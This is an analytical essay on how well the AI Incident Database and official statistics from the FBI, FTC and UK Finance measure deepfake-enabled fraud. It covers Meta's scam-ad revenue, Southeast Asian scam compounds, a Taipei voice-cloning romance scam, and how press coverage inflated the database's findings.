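The AIID has enough well-documented cases to show that fake endorsements, fake celebrity romances and cloned voices of relatives all occur. Correcting for reporting bias would not change that conclusion.

The entries are also good evidence of how the scams work. A description of the steps from advertisement to bank transfer can be accurate even if the archive contains too many cases of one kind, though that bias does affect which methods appear. Readers will learn much more about what victims see than about how the people behind the scams recruit staff or move money, which usually becomes public only when police or prosecutors describe an organisation, as they did in Taipei.

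An entry from Malta or Mongolia shows that somebody has reported a deepfake scam there. But a lack of entries from a country doesn't show that it has no deepfake fraud, because the database's contributors may not read its newspapers.

The entries also give a minimum number of cases, counting attempts as well as completed thefts. The minimum number of victims is far higher, because the Swedish entry alone reportedly covers thousands of people.

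The minimum is too low to help much for most purposes. Using the AIID, Mengesha and colleagues' software estimated that between 23 and 970,166 Americans lost money to deepfake investment scams in 2025.

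## Does other evidence show fraud on an industrial scale?

There is strong evidence outside the AIID that people run fraud like an industry and steal enormous sums. It is much less clear how much of this fraud uses AI, and nobody has a good count of how much uses deepfakes. The most useful official figure is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for 4.3% of the reported losses.

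### Meta's income from scam advertising

Atherton's only example of the advertising layer, Incident 1268, comes from a Reuters investigation published on 6 November 2025. The investigation was part of the work that won Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham a Pulitzer, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Reuters reviewed internal Meta documents from 2021 to 2025, written by the company's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff.

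The best-known figure is a projection from late 2024 that about 10% of Meta's revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Gulf Times' *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, a reprint of the investigation, reports that this total includes advertisements for illegal casinos and banned medical products. Meta's staff estimated that the company earned about $7 billion a year from a narrower category, "higher risk" scam advertisements, which show clear signs of fraud, and that users saw 15 billion of them every day.

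The 15 billion presumably counts every time an advertisement is shown, so one advertisement could account for millions. If both estimates are right, fraudsters were paying Meta about $1.28 per thousand appearances. At that price, the $45,000 that a Florida couple reportedly lost in one of the February cases would buy about 35 million appearances. These figures don't include the cost of making a clip, but they suggest that showing it to people costs very little compared with what a single victim can lose.

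According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% probability that the advertiser was committing fraud. From 2024, likely fraudsters below that threshold had to pay more to win an advertising auction. Meta intended this to make scams less profitable, but it also earned more from each scam advertisement that still ran. Users who clicked on one were likely to see more, because the personalisation system treated the click as a sign of interest.

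People set the limits on this software. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Some large advertisers could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

The figure that comes closest to measuring impersonation for profit is in a November 2024 document, which said Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that carried a higher legal risk. These included advertisements falsely claiming to represent a public figure or a consumer brand. But a fraudster can make such an advertisement with a stolen photograph instead of AI, and none of the published figures separates advertisements made with AI from the rest. The investigation therefore shows that the system behind the deepfakes is huge, but not how many deepfakes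 pass through it.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view of the company's work. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it included many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected one. He also denied that the 0.15% was a hard limit. Stone said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

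Stone's objection to the $16 billion figure is reasonable, since the estimate was broad by design. The fall in user reports is weaker evidence, because people may stop reporting scams if nothing happens when they do. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages.

Reuters followed up in December with figures for China. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta took about $18 billion in advertising revenue from the country in 2024, of which about $3 billion came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other prohibited content. The $3 billion also covers much more than fraud.

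Fraudsters don't always need to buy advertisements or use AI. Meta's staff estimated that users also encountered 22 billion unpaid scam attempts a day, including fake dating profiles and posts from stolen accounts. In one case, somebody took over a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account and posted a picture of a fake employment badge with her face on it. A former colleague lost C$40,000 because he thought he was dealing with a trusted friend. The scam used a familiar face, as Atherton's playbook requires, but it didn't depend on a deepfake.

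### Scam compounds and their suppliers

Long-running cryptocurrency investment frauds cause the largest reported scam losses in the United States. The FBI attributes them mainly to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force human trafficking victims to carry them out. In 2025 it received 61,559 complaints about these frauds, with losses of $7.2 billion.

A typical scam starts with a text message, an advertisement or a match on a dating app. The scammers move the conversation to a messaging service and introduce the target to supposed experts, who recommend a fake trading platform. The platform displays invented profits, and the scammers may offer loans so that the target can invest more. When the target tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees. A second group may later offer to recover the stolen money.

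AI can help scammers at two points in this sequence. The FBI says they often use it to produce thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient. Some also use synthetic videos and voices of celebrities or executives to make the investment look genuine. Generating conversations is probably more valuable to a compound, because writing messages to strangers is most of the work, but it involves no deepfake. People still have to run the compounds, keep the workers there and move the money.

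Prosecutors have started to bring cases against whole organisations. In March 2026, Taiwan indicted 62 people over alleged links to the Prince Group, a multinational network accused of running scam centres from Cambodia (Fatimah, 2026, *Taiwan indicts 62 linked to alleged scam center in Cambodia*). The United States has also accused the group.

Other people make a living supplying the scammers. A ring in Taiwan created social media accounts to sell to fraud factories abroad, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Local media described it as the first ring found in Taiwan to use deepfakes and Starlink, the satellite internet service. The AIID's entries on the KT and 007TG platforms point to a similar market in software.

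A market like this is better evidence of an industry than a gang with several departments is, because a fraudster can buy a ready-made part of the operation from a specialist. The specialist can still be small. In the Taiwanese case, police detained the ring's alleged financier and three accomplices, and seized 320 smartphones, six computers and just over NT$120,000 (about $3,800) in cash.

### What AI did in the Taipei romance scam

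Focus Taiwan's *57 indicted over NT$900 million voice-cloning romance scam* (2026) gives the most detailed account of AI inside a large fraud, the Taipei romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims. It describes the scheme team by team. Its details are allegations, and the case is at an early stage.

The first team set up dating profiles with the names and photographs of real women who worked for the group. Other employees pretended to be those women in online chats. They first asked men to buy fish oil or power banks for NT$1,000 to 2,000, supposedly to help the woman meet a sales target. Once a man seemed attached, they asked for phones and air purifiers, and later for money to pay medical bills or debts from cosmetic surgery. The women themselves went on dates with some victims, sometimes had sex with them, and collected the gifts.

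The group's engineer wrote voice-changing software that let employees sound like these women on the phone. Liberty Times adds that the program learned the women's voiceprints and took over some of the conversations. The group presumably needed the software because one woman could not call hundreds of men, and a man who had met her in person would notice if somebody else answered her phone.

AI let many employees share one woman's identity, but people still did most of the work. They wrote to the victims, met them and judged when to ask for more. Managers held monthly reviews and allegedly punished those who missed their targets with electric shocks and sexual abuse. The engineer had also built a system for tracking staff performance.

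The alleged losses of at least NT$900 million average about NT$45,000 ($1,400) per victim. This is a mass-market fraud, unlike the losses of retirement savings that tend to make the news. But the total covers everyone the group allegedly cheated since 2022, including men who bought a power bank after a text chat and may never have heard a cloned voice. The case is therefore good evidence that a large, organised fraud used AI, but the total is a poor measure of how much money the AI brought in.

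### What the official figures count

Besides the FBI, two organisations publish long-running series on fraud losses. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) compiles reports from consumers, and *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) gives its totals for 2025. UK Finance, the trade association for British banks and payment companies, publishes their figures in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

| Source | What it counts | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Share linked to AI |
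|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints about internet crime | $20.9 billion | Up 26% | 4.3% |
| FTC | Consumer reports of fraud | $15.9 billion | Up about 25% | No figure |
| UK Finance | Payment fraud with a confirmed loss | £1.28 billion | Up 4% | No figure |

The FTC's database includes reports from the FBI's complaint center, so adding the two American totals would count some reports twice. Only the FBI gives a figure for AI, and 2025 was the first year it did so.

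### The FBI's figure for AI

The FBI received 22,364 complaints that it labelled "AI Related", with losses of $893 million. Cybernews found 107 deepfake frauds worldwide in the AIID for 2025. The two counts use different definitions, but the gap gives some idea of how few cases are entered in the database.

The FBI applies its label when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". In practice, this depends on what victims noticed and chose to write down. Analysts review complaints where appropriate and can add descriptions, but nobody examines the video or voice in each case.

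| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
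| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses, which fits the pattern in the February roundup. Cloning the voice of a relative in trouble is perhaps the most famous AI scam, but victims reported losing only a little over $5 million to these "distress" scams, a very small share of the total.

The FBI does not publish a separate figure for deepfakes. Its AI total includes fake celebrity endorsements and romance scams in which a chatbot wrote the messages. It may also include scams that involved no AI. Someone who lost money to "Quantum AI" would naturally mention AI when describing the investment, even if the fraudsters had used only a website and a telephone.

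Undercounting is probably the larger error, since many victims cannot tell that a message or video came from AI. The New York ring accused of using AI to mimic executives allegedly took about $129 million. That is more than four times the FBI's figure for AI-related business email compromise in 2025, although the alleged thefts may not all belong to that year or category.

The FBI also argues that the gap between the $632 million and the total for investment fraud shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap doesn't show this, because it would also exist if most investment scammers did not use AI.

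A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Leaving aside false mentions of AI:

recorded share = true share × share of AI-related losses whose victims mention AI

Victims mentioned AI for 7.3% of recorded losses to investment fraud in America. If they mention it for half of the losses in which it played a part, the true share is about 15%. If they mention it for a fifth, the true share is 37%, and if they mention it for a tenth, it is 73%. Nobody has measured how often victims mention AI when it played a part, so it could plausibly be involved in a small share of these losses or in most of them.

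### Why the other totals cannot settle it

The FTC's statistics sort reports by type of scam, first method of contact and method of payment. Imposter scams, the category that sounds closest to deepfake fraud, accounted for more than a million reports and $3.5 billion in losses, but they mostly reflect an older kind of deception. According to the FTC, some of the costliest cases start with a fake security alert, often from a bank, and a caller who claims to work for a bank does not need to sound like anyone in particular. A deepfake of Elon Musk recommending a trading platform would probably be counted as an investment scam instead, a category with $7.9 billion in reported losses.

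These totals also leave out most victims. The FTC estimated that the full cost of fraud to American consumers in 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion, about 16 times what they had reported. The multiplier is very uncertain. In *Consumer Protection*, testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, Bagdoyan (2026) cites an estimate that 15% of fraud victims report the crime to law enforcement. That would imply about seven victims for every report, compared with about 20 at the 4.8% complaint rate that Mengesha and colleagues used.

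Even the number of reported scams is uncertain. Bagdoyan found that the US government has no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of how many there are. The FBI's complaint form has no box for marking a complaint as a scam, so the bureau had to compile a 2023 total specially for the auditors. It counted about 589,000 complaints involving $10.55 billion. The FBI will find it even harder to count the scams that used deepfakes.

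UK Finance has firmer evidence of each loss, because its members count only cases in which money left an account. Two defrauded accounts count as two cases, even if they belong to the same person. In authorised fraud, the customer is tricked into making the payment. Members sort these cases into eight types, none of which depends on the technology the fraudster used.

Losses to authorised fraud rose by 19% in 2025, to £576 million. Losses to investment scams rose by 40% to a record £221.5 million, and losses to romance scams rose by 23% to a record £39.2 million. But losses to fraudsters who posed as the police or a bank fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020, and losses to those who posed as a company's chief executive fell to £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021.

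This would be surprising if cloned voices were driving British fraud, since impersonating a bank official or a boss seems an obvious use for them. But banks have also become better at stopping these scams. They can check whether the name on an account matches the one the customer typed, which helps when a customer means to pay a real company but has the wrong details. The check does little to protect someone who believes in a fake investment and wants to pay the person behind it. Criminals may therefore be using more AI in bank impersonation and still stealing less.

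Fraud in general is easily confused with AI fraud. *AI-Enabled Scams Cause Surge in UK Financial Fraud Losses* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's automated monitor, links criminals' use of AI to losses of more than £576 million in 2025. That is UK Finance's total for all authorised fraud, whether or not it involved AI, and includes payments for concert tickets and second-hand phones that never arrived.

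### Why attempts can rise much faster than losses

Companies that sell fraud detection often report steeper growth than the official series. Two of them, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, wrote a foreword to UK Finance's report. In it, BioCatch reports that scam attempts rose by 62% in 2025 at nine British financial institutions with more than 100 million accounts between them. UK Finance's count of confirmed authorised fraud cases rose by 7% in the same year.

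Both numbers could be right, because they measure different things. An attempt that the bank blocks, or that the customer sees through, appears in the first figure but not the second. The number of attempts also depends on what the software recognises as an attempt, so better detection can raise it even if criminals' behaviour doesn't change. BioCatch's 62% covers scams of every kind, not only those involving deepfakes. The foreword warns that criminals use deepfakes to get through identity checks when they open accounts, but gives no figure for how often this happens.

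The same caution applies to any deepfake growth rate based on identity checks. If a company flags one suspicious selfie in 1,000 one year and three in 1,000 the next, it can truthfully report a rise of 200%. The figure would measure attempts to open accounts with that company's customers, and most of those attempts might have failed.

### Has AI caused a large rise?

Mike Centrella, a former senior official at the US Secret Service, says in Straight Arrow's *Can law enforcement catch up to AI scams?* that the increase in American losses is almost certainly due to AI, which lets criminals commit fraud quickly and at a large scale.

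There is a good argument for this view. Reported losses rose by about a quarter in one year in both American series, while AI tools were becoming cheaper and better. In Britain, the fastest-growing scams include investment and romance fraud, where a convincing endorsement or a patient correspondent is most useful. And since victims often fail to notice AI, its recorded share would be low even if its real share were high.

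The timing is less convincing over a longer period. British losses to investment scams were £171.7 million in 2021. They fell by 37% to £107.8 million in 2023, while voice and image generators were spreading, and doubled over the next two years. Total losses to payment fraud in 2025 were still slightly below those of 2021. UK Finance warns that victims can take years to discover an investment or romance scam, so some of the losses it recorded in 2025 date from earlier years.

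The American increase also has other explanations. The FTC attributes the rise in losses since 2020 largely to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. Long cryptocurrency scams can produce losses of that size with forced labour and a fake trading platform. The compounds that run these scams do not depend on AI, though it may make them more productive.

Total losses reported to the FBI grew by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. The $893 million of AI-related losses would explain only about 21% of that growth, even if all of them were new and none would have happened without AI. Any larger effect would have to come from cases in which nobody mentioned AI, so its size is a matter of judgement.

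The evidence therefore supports "industrial" much better as a description of how people organise fraud than of how much deepfake fraud there is. The Meta documents, the compounds and the Taipei indictment all show divided labour, performance targets or bought-in services, and in Taipei the voice software was one part of the system. As a description of quantity, the word suits fraud as a whole, which UK Finance says "operates on an industrial scale". For AI-related fraud, the FBI's figures show reported losses of hundreds of millions of dollars a year in one country, even allowing for some mislabelled complaints. Deepfake fraud accounts for an unknown part of those losses, plus any losses from deepfakes that victims failed to recognise.

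The FBI's report for 2026 should allow the first year-to-year comparison of AI-related complaints. A rise would not necessarily mean that AI fraud had increased. The label depends on victims mentioning AI, and they may do so more often because they have heard more about it.

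## How did the press restate the figures?

The Guardian's article of 6 February 2026, by Aisha Down, got most of the roundup's details right. Its headline changed the meaning more, calling the roundup a "study" and describing the fraud as being on an "industrial scale". The article also included cases and statistics from elsewhere, which some outlets later confused with the database's findings. The most serious mistake was in TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026), published on 9 February, which described £9.4 billion of losses to scams of every kind as losses to "AI fraud".

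### What The Guardian changed

| Subject | Atherton's roundup | The Guardian | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of publication | A blog post reviewing new entries | A "study" | The word implies a research method that the post did not have |
| Scale | Fraud is "a default business model" with an "industrial fraud stack" | Fraud is on an "industrial scale" | A claim about how fraudsters work became one about how much fraud there is |
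| Number of examples | 18 impersonation cases cited, with no total | "More than a dozen" | Nothing |
| Premier of Western Australia | Roger Cook | Robert Cook | The first name is wrong |
| Medical scams | Fake doctors' endorsements, one of them for a lipedema cream | Deepfake doctors promoting skin creams | One cream became several |
| Cost | Clips "can be produced at low cost" | The tools are cheap and easy to use at scale | Very little |

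"Study" and "industrial scale" are more misleading together than either would be alone, because readers will assume that somebody measured the scale of the fraud, which Atherton had not done. Editors usually write a newspaper's headlines, so the wording may not have been Down's.

The article's text gives a better idea of the evidence. "More than a dozen" fairly describes the 18 cases Atherton cites and is cautious, since the full list has 25 clear ones. A careful reader might have wondered how a dozen or so examples could show fraud on an industrial scale.

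### The cases the article added

The article's most striking example, a finance director at a multinational company in Singapore who paid scammers nearly $500,000, is not in the February batch. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes the case and gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

On 24 March 2025, somebody posing as the company's chief financial officer contacted the director on WhatsApp about a restructuring of the regional business. A supposed lawyer then called to stress confidentiality, and the scammers had the director sign a non-disclosure agreement. The next day he joined a Zoom meeting in which the scammers used deepfakes to impersonate the chief executive and others. On 26 March he transferred more than US$499,000 to a local company account that the scammers controlled.

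He realised it was a scam on 27 March, when the scammers asked for another $1.4 million, and he alerted the company's bank. By then more than $494,000 had gone to accounts in Hong Kong. Hong Kong police stopped all of that money the following day, and Singapore police seized the remaining $5,000 or so. The Guardian's figure is therefore correct as the amount paid, but the scammers do not seem to have kept any of it.

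The case is good evidence that a fake meeting can fool a senior employee, at least when a fake lawyer and a secrecy agreement have discouraged him from asking colleagues. But it differs from the frauds in the roundup. None of the 25 clear cases in the batch involved a fake meeting of company executives, and most were investment or health pitches that used a familiar face.

The article also told the story of a fake job candidate, which IT Brew had reported in *An AI security company's tango with a deepfake applicant* (2026), published on the same day as the roundup. Jason Rebholz, who runs the small company Evoke Security, advertised jobs on LinkedIn in January. A stranger whose profile picture was a cartoon character recommended a security researcher called Kenta, then pressed Rebholz to answer Kenta's email quickly.

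Kenta joined the video interview with the camera off and took 30 to 45 seconds to turn it on. The face looked too soft, and Kenta laughed when Rebholz asked about his career. Rebholz recorded part of the call and gave it to Moveris, a deepfake detection company, which put the chance of face-swapping at 95%. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company iProov, thought the attempt was low-effort and did not know what the candidate wanted. Nobody reported losing money. Under the rule used to count the February entries, the interview would be a doubtful case.

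Down also interviewed researchers who had not worked on the roundup, including Fred Heiding, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Harvard. According to TechCentral.ie, Heiding told The Guardian that the models were getting better and cheaper, and that almost anyone could now use them. He considered voice cloning already good enough for scams, but thought fake video still needed to improve. His comments support Atherton's point about low costs, for which the roundup cited no entry, but do not show how many people use the tools for fraud.

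Mylius, the source of the "11 of the past 12 months" figure, was less independent, because his MIT tracker sorts the database's own entries. Readers could easily have mistaken the figure for independent confirmation. In January he told TIME that the database's lack of structure made it "very, very difficult to see patterns over whole datasets", which was the problem his tracker was meant to solve.

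### Where the £9.4 billion came from

The Guardian gave £9.4 billion as an estimate of what UK consumers had lost to fraud in general. The figure comes from a survey of 2,000 adults for the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit that published the results in *State of Scams in the United Kingdom* (2025). The British fraud-prevention service Cifas worked on the report, and Cifas' *£9.4 billion stolen from UK consumers in a year* (2025) explains how the polling company Opinium carried out the survey.

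One in five respondents said that scammers had taken money from them in the past 12 months, and the average victim had lost £878.60. Applying those answers to the whole country gives the total:

20% × £878.60 × about 53.5 million adults = £9.4 billion

Cifas does not give the number of adults, but the total implies 53.5 million, which is close to the UK's adult population.

The estimate therefore depends on what about 400 people remembered losing. Chance alone could put the true share of victims anywhere from about 18% to 22%, which would move the total between roughly £8.6 billion and £10.2 billion. The average loss is probably even less certain, because a few large losses can change it a lot. The researchers removed the highest 2–5% of reported losses to limit this effect, but that may also have removed some of the big investment scams most likely to have involved a deepfake.

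The calculation does not separate deepfakes, or AI of any kind, from other fraud. Shopping scams, the most common type, affected 45% of victims. AI comes up only once in Cifas' announcement, when an executive from a banking software company mentions criminals' "AI-driven tactics".

Press reports also changed the period the losses covered. Opinium finished its interviews on 10 March 2025, so the losses date from roughly March 2024 to March 2025. The Guardian gave the period as nine months instead of 12. TechCentral.ie specified the first nine months of 2025, most of which came after the survey had ended.

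The figure is not evidence that fraud was growing either. A year earlier, Cifas' *Scammers stole £11.4 billion from UK people in last 12 months* (2024) had reported a larger total from the same series, up £4 billion on the year before. The totals for the three years were therefore about £7.4 billion, £11.4 billion and £9.4 billion. The latest fall may not be real, because GASA tightened its methods in 2025.

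*The ripples of scams*, a survey by Strange, Leader and Niblett for the consumer organisation Which?, estimated that people in the UK lost £960 million to scams in 12 months, about a tenth of GASA's figure. The periods differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Banks and payment companies confirmed £576 million of losses in 2025 to frauds that tricked customers into paying.

Underreporting to the police cannot explain why the banks' figure is so much lower, because banks do not depend on police reports. In GASA's survey, 77% of victims said they had told their payment service about the scam. Banks may treat many of these complaints as disputes with sellers, or people may overstate their losses in surveys. Either way, £9.4 billion is at the high end of the available estimates, even for fraud of all kinds.

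TechCentral.ie called the whole £9.4 billion "AI fraud", which implies that AI was involved in all of it. As a rough comparison, complaints that mentioned AI accounted for 4.3% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. The same share of £9.4 billion would be about £400 million, though the true share in Britain could be much higher because many victims do not notice AI.

TechCentral.ie's article carries a credit to another outlet, Business AM, so the change may have happened there.

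### How later versions drifted

Like The Guardian, Breitbart called Premier Roger Cook "Robert Cook". The mistake is trivial, but the roundup gives the right name in the title of Incident 1261, so Breitbart almost certainly took its version from The Guardian without checking the original.

PaymentsJournal misstated the count even though it drew on the original analysis. It quoted Atherton's phrase "largest, most repetitive thread" and described several of the cases, but reported that the database had documented "more than a hundred separate deepfake incidents" between November 2025 and January 2026. That number can only be the 108 entries in the whole batch, which was not limited to deepfakes.

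At least 44 of the 108 titles are unrelated to deepfakes. They include five incidents involving Waymo's self-driving cars, several copyright lawsuits, a false earthquake alert and a drive-through ordering system that received an order for 18,000 cups of water. That leaves at most 64 deepfake incidents, and fewer if the term excludes invented scenes that show no real person.

PaymentsJournal also treated the three months when editors added the entries as the months when the scams happened, but one of its examples, the fake endorsement by Andrew Forrest, dates from January 2024. PaymentsJournal called investment scams the "fastest-growing use case" for deepfakes, although the roundup does not compare growth rates. TechCentral.ie's headline similarly added "increasingly widespread".

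The version furthest from the original is *Deepfake Fraud Reaches Industrial Scale* (2026), which the AI news site Creati.ai dated 6 February, the day of The Guardian's article. It never mentions the AI Incident Database, credits the "new study" to Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, and presents The Guardian as having corroborated Sumsub's research. It still uses the phrase "impersonation for profit" and mentions the skin creams and the premier of Western Australia, all of which came from the roundup.

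Creati.ai's mix-up introduced figures that did not come from the database. The article reports a tenfold rise in detected deepfakes at financial technology companies and a fall in the cost of a fake identity from about $150 to $2. A reader who knew that the "industrial scale" study was the AIID's could easily assume that the AIID had measured these changes.

Creati.ai also replaced the Singapore case with a "recent" one from The Guardian, in which a finance employee sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with fake colleagues. The details match the fraud against the engineering company Arup, which the AI Incident Database's *Unknown deepfake technology developers* page lists as Incident 634, dated 2 February 2024. That case was two years old and involved about 50 times as much money as the Singapore case.

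All of these errors except the premier's name made deepfake fraud look larger, newer or faster-growing than the roundup did. Part of the reason may be that the roundup included no total for deepfake fraud, so writers who wanted a number had to use 108, which counted something else, or find one in another source.

### How the database responded

Atherton discussed the coverage in a single sentence of the May 2026 roundup, writing that The Guardian had taken up the analysis in an article on "industrialized deepfake fraud". He did not object to "study" or "industrial scale", or mention the premier's name. His word "industrialized" is closer to the February post than to the headline.

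Atherton might reasonably have been content with the article, which credited the database, stated the number of examples fairly and sought other opinions. It also brought the work to a much larger audience, which matters to an archive that relies on volunteers and donations. But his acceptance of the article is not a substitute for a measurement that the roundup did not contain.

The May post also describes scale more cautiously than the February one. One of its headings calls the pattern in synthetic-media fraud "more specific than 'more deepfakes'", and the text beneath it describes how scammers choose local celebrities and doctors. Atherton writes that fraud features so heavily among the new entries because deepfake scams "remain prominent in reporting".

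### Does news coverage inflate the counts?

Atherton's explanation describes the first half of a possible feedback loop. News reports become database entries, an editor finds a pattern in the entries, and newspapers report the pattern. If that coverage encourages journalists to write about more deepfake scams, or readers to submit more of them, the next batch of entries will contain more fraud and seem to confirm the finding, even if fraudsters have not changed what they do.

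News stories can also rely on outsiders' counts of earlier press coverage. When Cybernews counted the incidents for 2025, TechRound reported the result as recorded harm reaching "a new level", although Cybernews had counted only cases that the press had covered.

Mylius and McGregor, the database's founder, both recognise the danger. In a framework they wrote with Mengesha and others, they warn that media attention alone can raise a raw count.

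The AIID has some protection against simple repetition because editors attach new articles about a known case to the existing entry. The Arup fraud, for example, has 30 reports but counts as one incident. If an editor added Creati.ai's retelling, it would become the 31st report and the number of incidents would stay the same.

Articles about a trend are harder to handle because they do not describe one event. The AIID's editors are supposed to file most of them as issues, but some similar material becomes incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched for chatbot self-harm cases and found 12 matches in the AIID for 2025. Six were about individual people, three were safety tests, and three were what the researchers call composite narratives, which combine many cases or describe a general problem.

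One of the three drew on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and another on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters. These two raised the model's estimate of the number of harmful conversations in the archive from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Anyone who added up the harm in the entries would have found a huge increase, mostly from these two general reports.

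The OECD's automated monitor is more exposed to the problem. One of its incidents, *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), is based on an article that discussed deepfakes in general and gave their growth as nearly 900%. The monitor's software classified the article as an incident because it described real harm, including financial scams. The article therefore added one to a count that people use to measure the growth of deepfakes.

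In July 2026, the OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* listed $893 million of losses in the United States and £1.28 billion of fraud in the UK. The US figure matches the FBI's total for complaints that mention AI. The UK figure matches the British payment industry's total for fraud of every kind, so, like the £9.4 billion, it counts all fraud but is presented as AI fraud.

This kind of material can make up most of a count in the monitor. The search for self-harm cases found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, though another paper by the same group gives 55 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite narratives, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. This reduced a nearly tenfold rise to a threefold one, and the remaining numbers are too small to support any trend.

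That is good evidence that news coverage can inflate a database's count, but it concerns chatbots and the OECD's monitor. Nobody has published a similar check of the AIID's deepfake fraud entries. Such a check would probably remove far fewer entries, because most of the February fraud titles describe a particular scam, with a named victim or a named person whose likeness the scammers used.

The batches that followed The Guardian's article roughly test the second half of the loop. If the publicity had set off a wave of new reports, the number of fraud entries should have risen. By the rule used to recount the February list, the three batches have 25, 22 and 21 clear cases. Atherton's scam group, which is wider, grew from 22 entries in the May roundup to 27 in the August one, but its share fell from 20% to 18% because the whole batch grew faster. At least nine of the scams in the May roundup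 came from Atherton's Balkan searches, and most of those dated from 2023 and 2024, so publicity in February 2026 can hardly have produced them.

The test could miss a small effect because the totals depend so heavily on what editors searched for. It also cannot detect a loop that began before February, and by then fake celebrity investment videos had been a familiar news story for years. But there is no clear sign that the article itself inflated the database's count of deepfake fraud.

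Press attention can also lead to fewer reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, uses the AIID as one part of an index of incidents and considers both effects. Public interest in AI leads to more reports, but as AI becomes routine, each incident may attract less coverage. The authors suspect that underreporting is by far the larger problem, although they do not measure either effect. Deepfake fraud may be especially prone to underreporting. A fake Elon Musk selling cryptocurrency was news in 2023, but after enough headlines about a "default business model", editors may see little reason to cover another.
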